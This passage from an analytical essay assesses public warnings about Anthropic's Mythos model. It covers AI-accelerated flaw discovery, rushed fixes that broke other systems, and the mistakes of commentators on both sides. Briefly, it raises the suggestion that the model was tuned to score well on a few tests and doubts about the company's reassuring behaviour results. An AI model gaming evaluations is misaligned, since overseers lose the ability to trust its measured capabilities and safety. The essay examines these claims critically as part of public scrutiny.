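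AI may still have contributed. Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, wrote that AI had tripled the rate at which people discovered flaws, which pressured companies to rush out repairs that broke other things. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) cites a news report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same. If so, some of the damage came from the defensive work that Glasswing was meant to encourage. Anthropic had written in May that finding flaws quickly and fixing them slowly would create new risks, but the risk it described was that attackers would exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

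By December, the warning had held up well on what the model could do and how soon others would catch up. Its accuracy about harm is harder to judge. Attackers were using AI, but nobody had shown how many attacks happened because of models like Mythos. An unrestricted release in April might have caused many more attacks, or it might have been as uneventful as GPT-5.5's launch.

### Mistakes on both sides

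Friedman and Wiblin turned a claim about software flaws into one about nearly every computer or power grid in the world. Wiblin also repeated the 72% figure without the conditions of the test. But he did tell listeners when he was going beyond Anthropic's documents, and he spent much of his recording explaining why they shouldn't rely on the company's reassuring results about the model's behaviour. He was more sceptical of Anthropic's reassurances than of its warnings. That makes sense if the company gains more from reassuring people than from alarming them, but he didn't argue that it does.

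The people who dismissed the warning made mistakes too. Marcus summed up the companies' habit as "scare, hype, release". That describes the order of events accurately, but an honest company that waited until it had safeguards would have followed the same order. Schneier said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He had some support, but Mythos's main advance was in exploiting flaws.

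Newport suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a few tests. AISI's network simulations and Epoch AI's index make that very unlikely. He also proposed almost entirely discounting what AI companies say until somebody independent has checked it. That rule is sensible before independent tests have been done, but he should have checked the small-model experiment just as carefully before using it against Anthropic.
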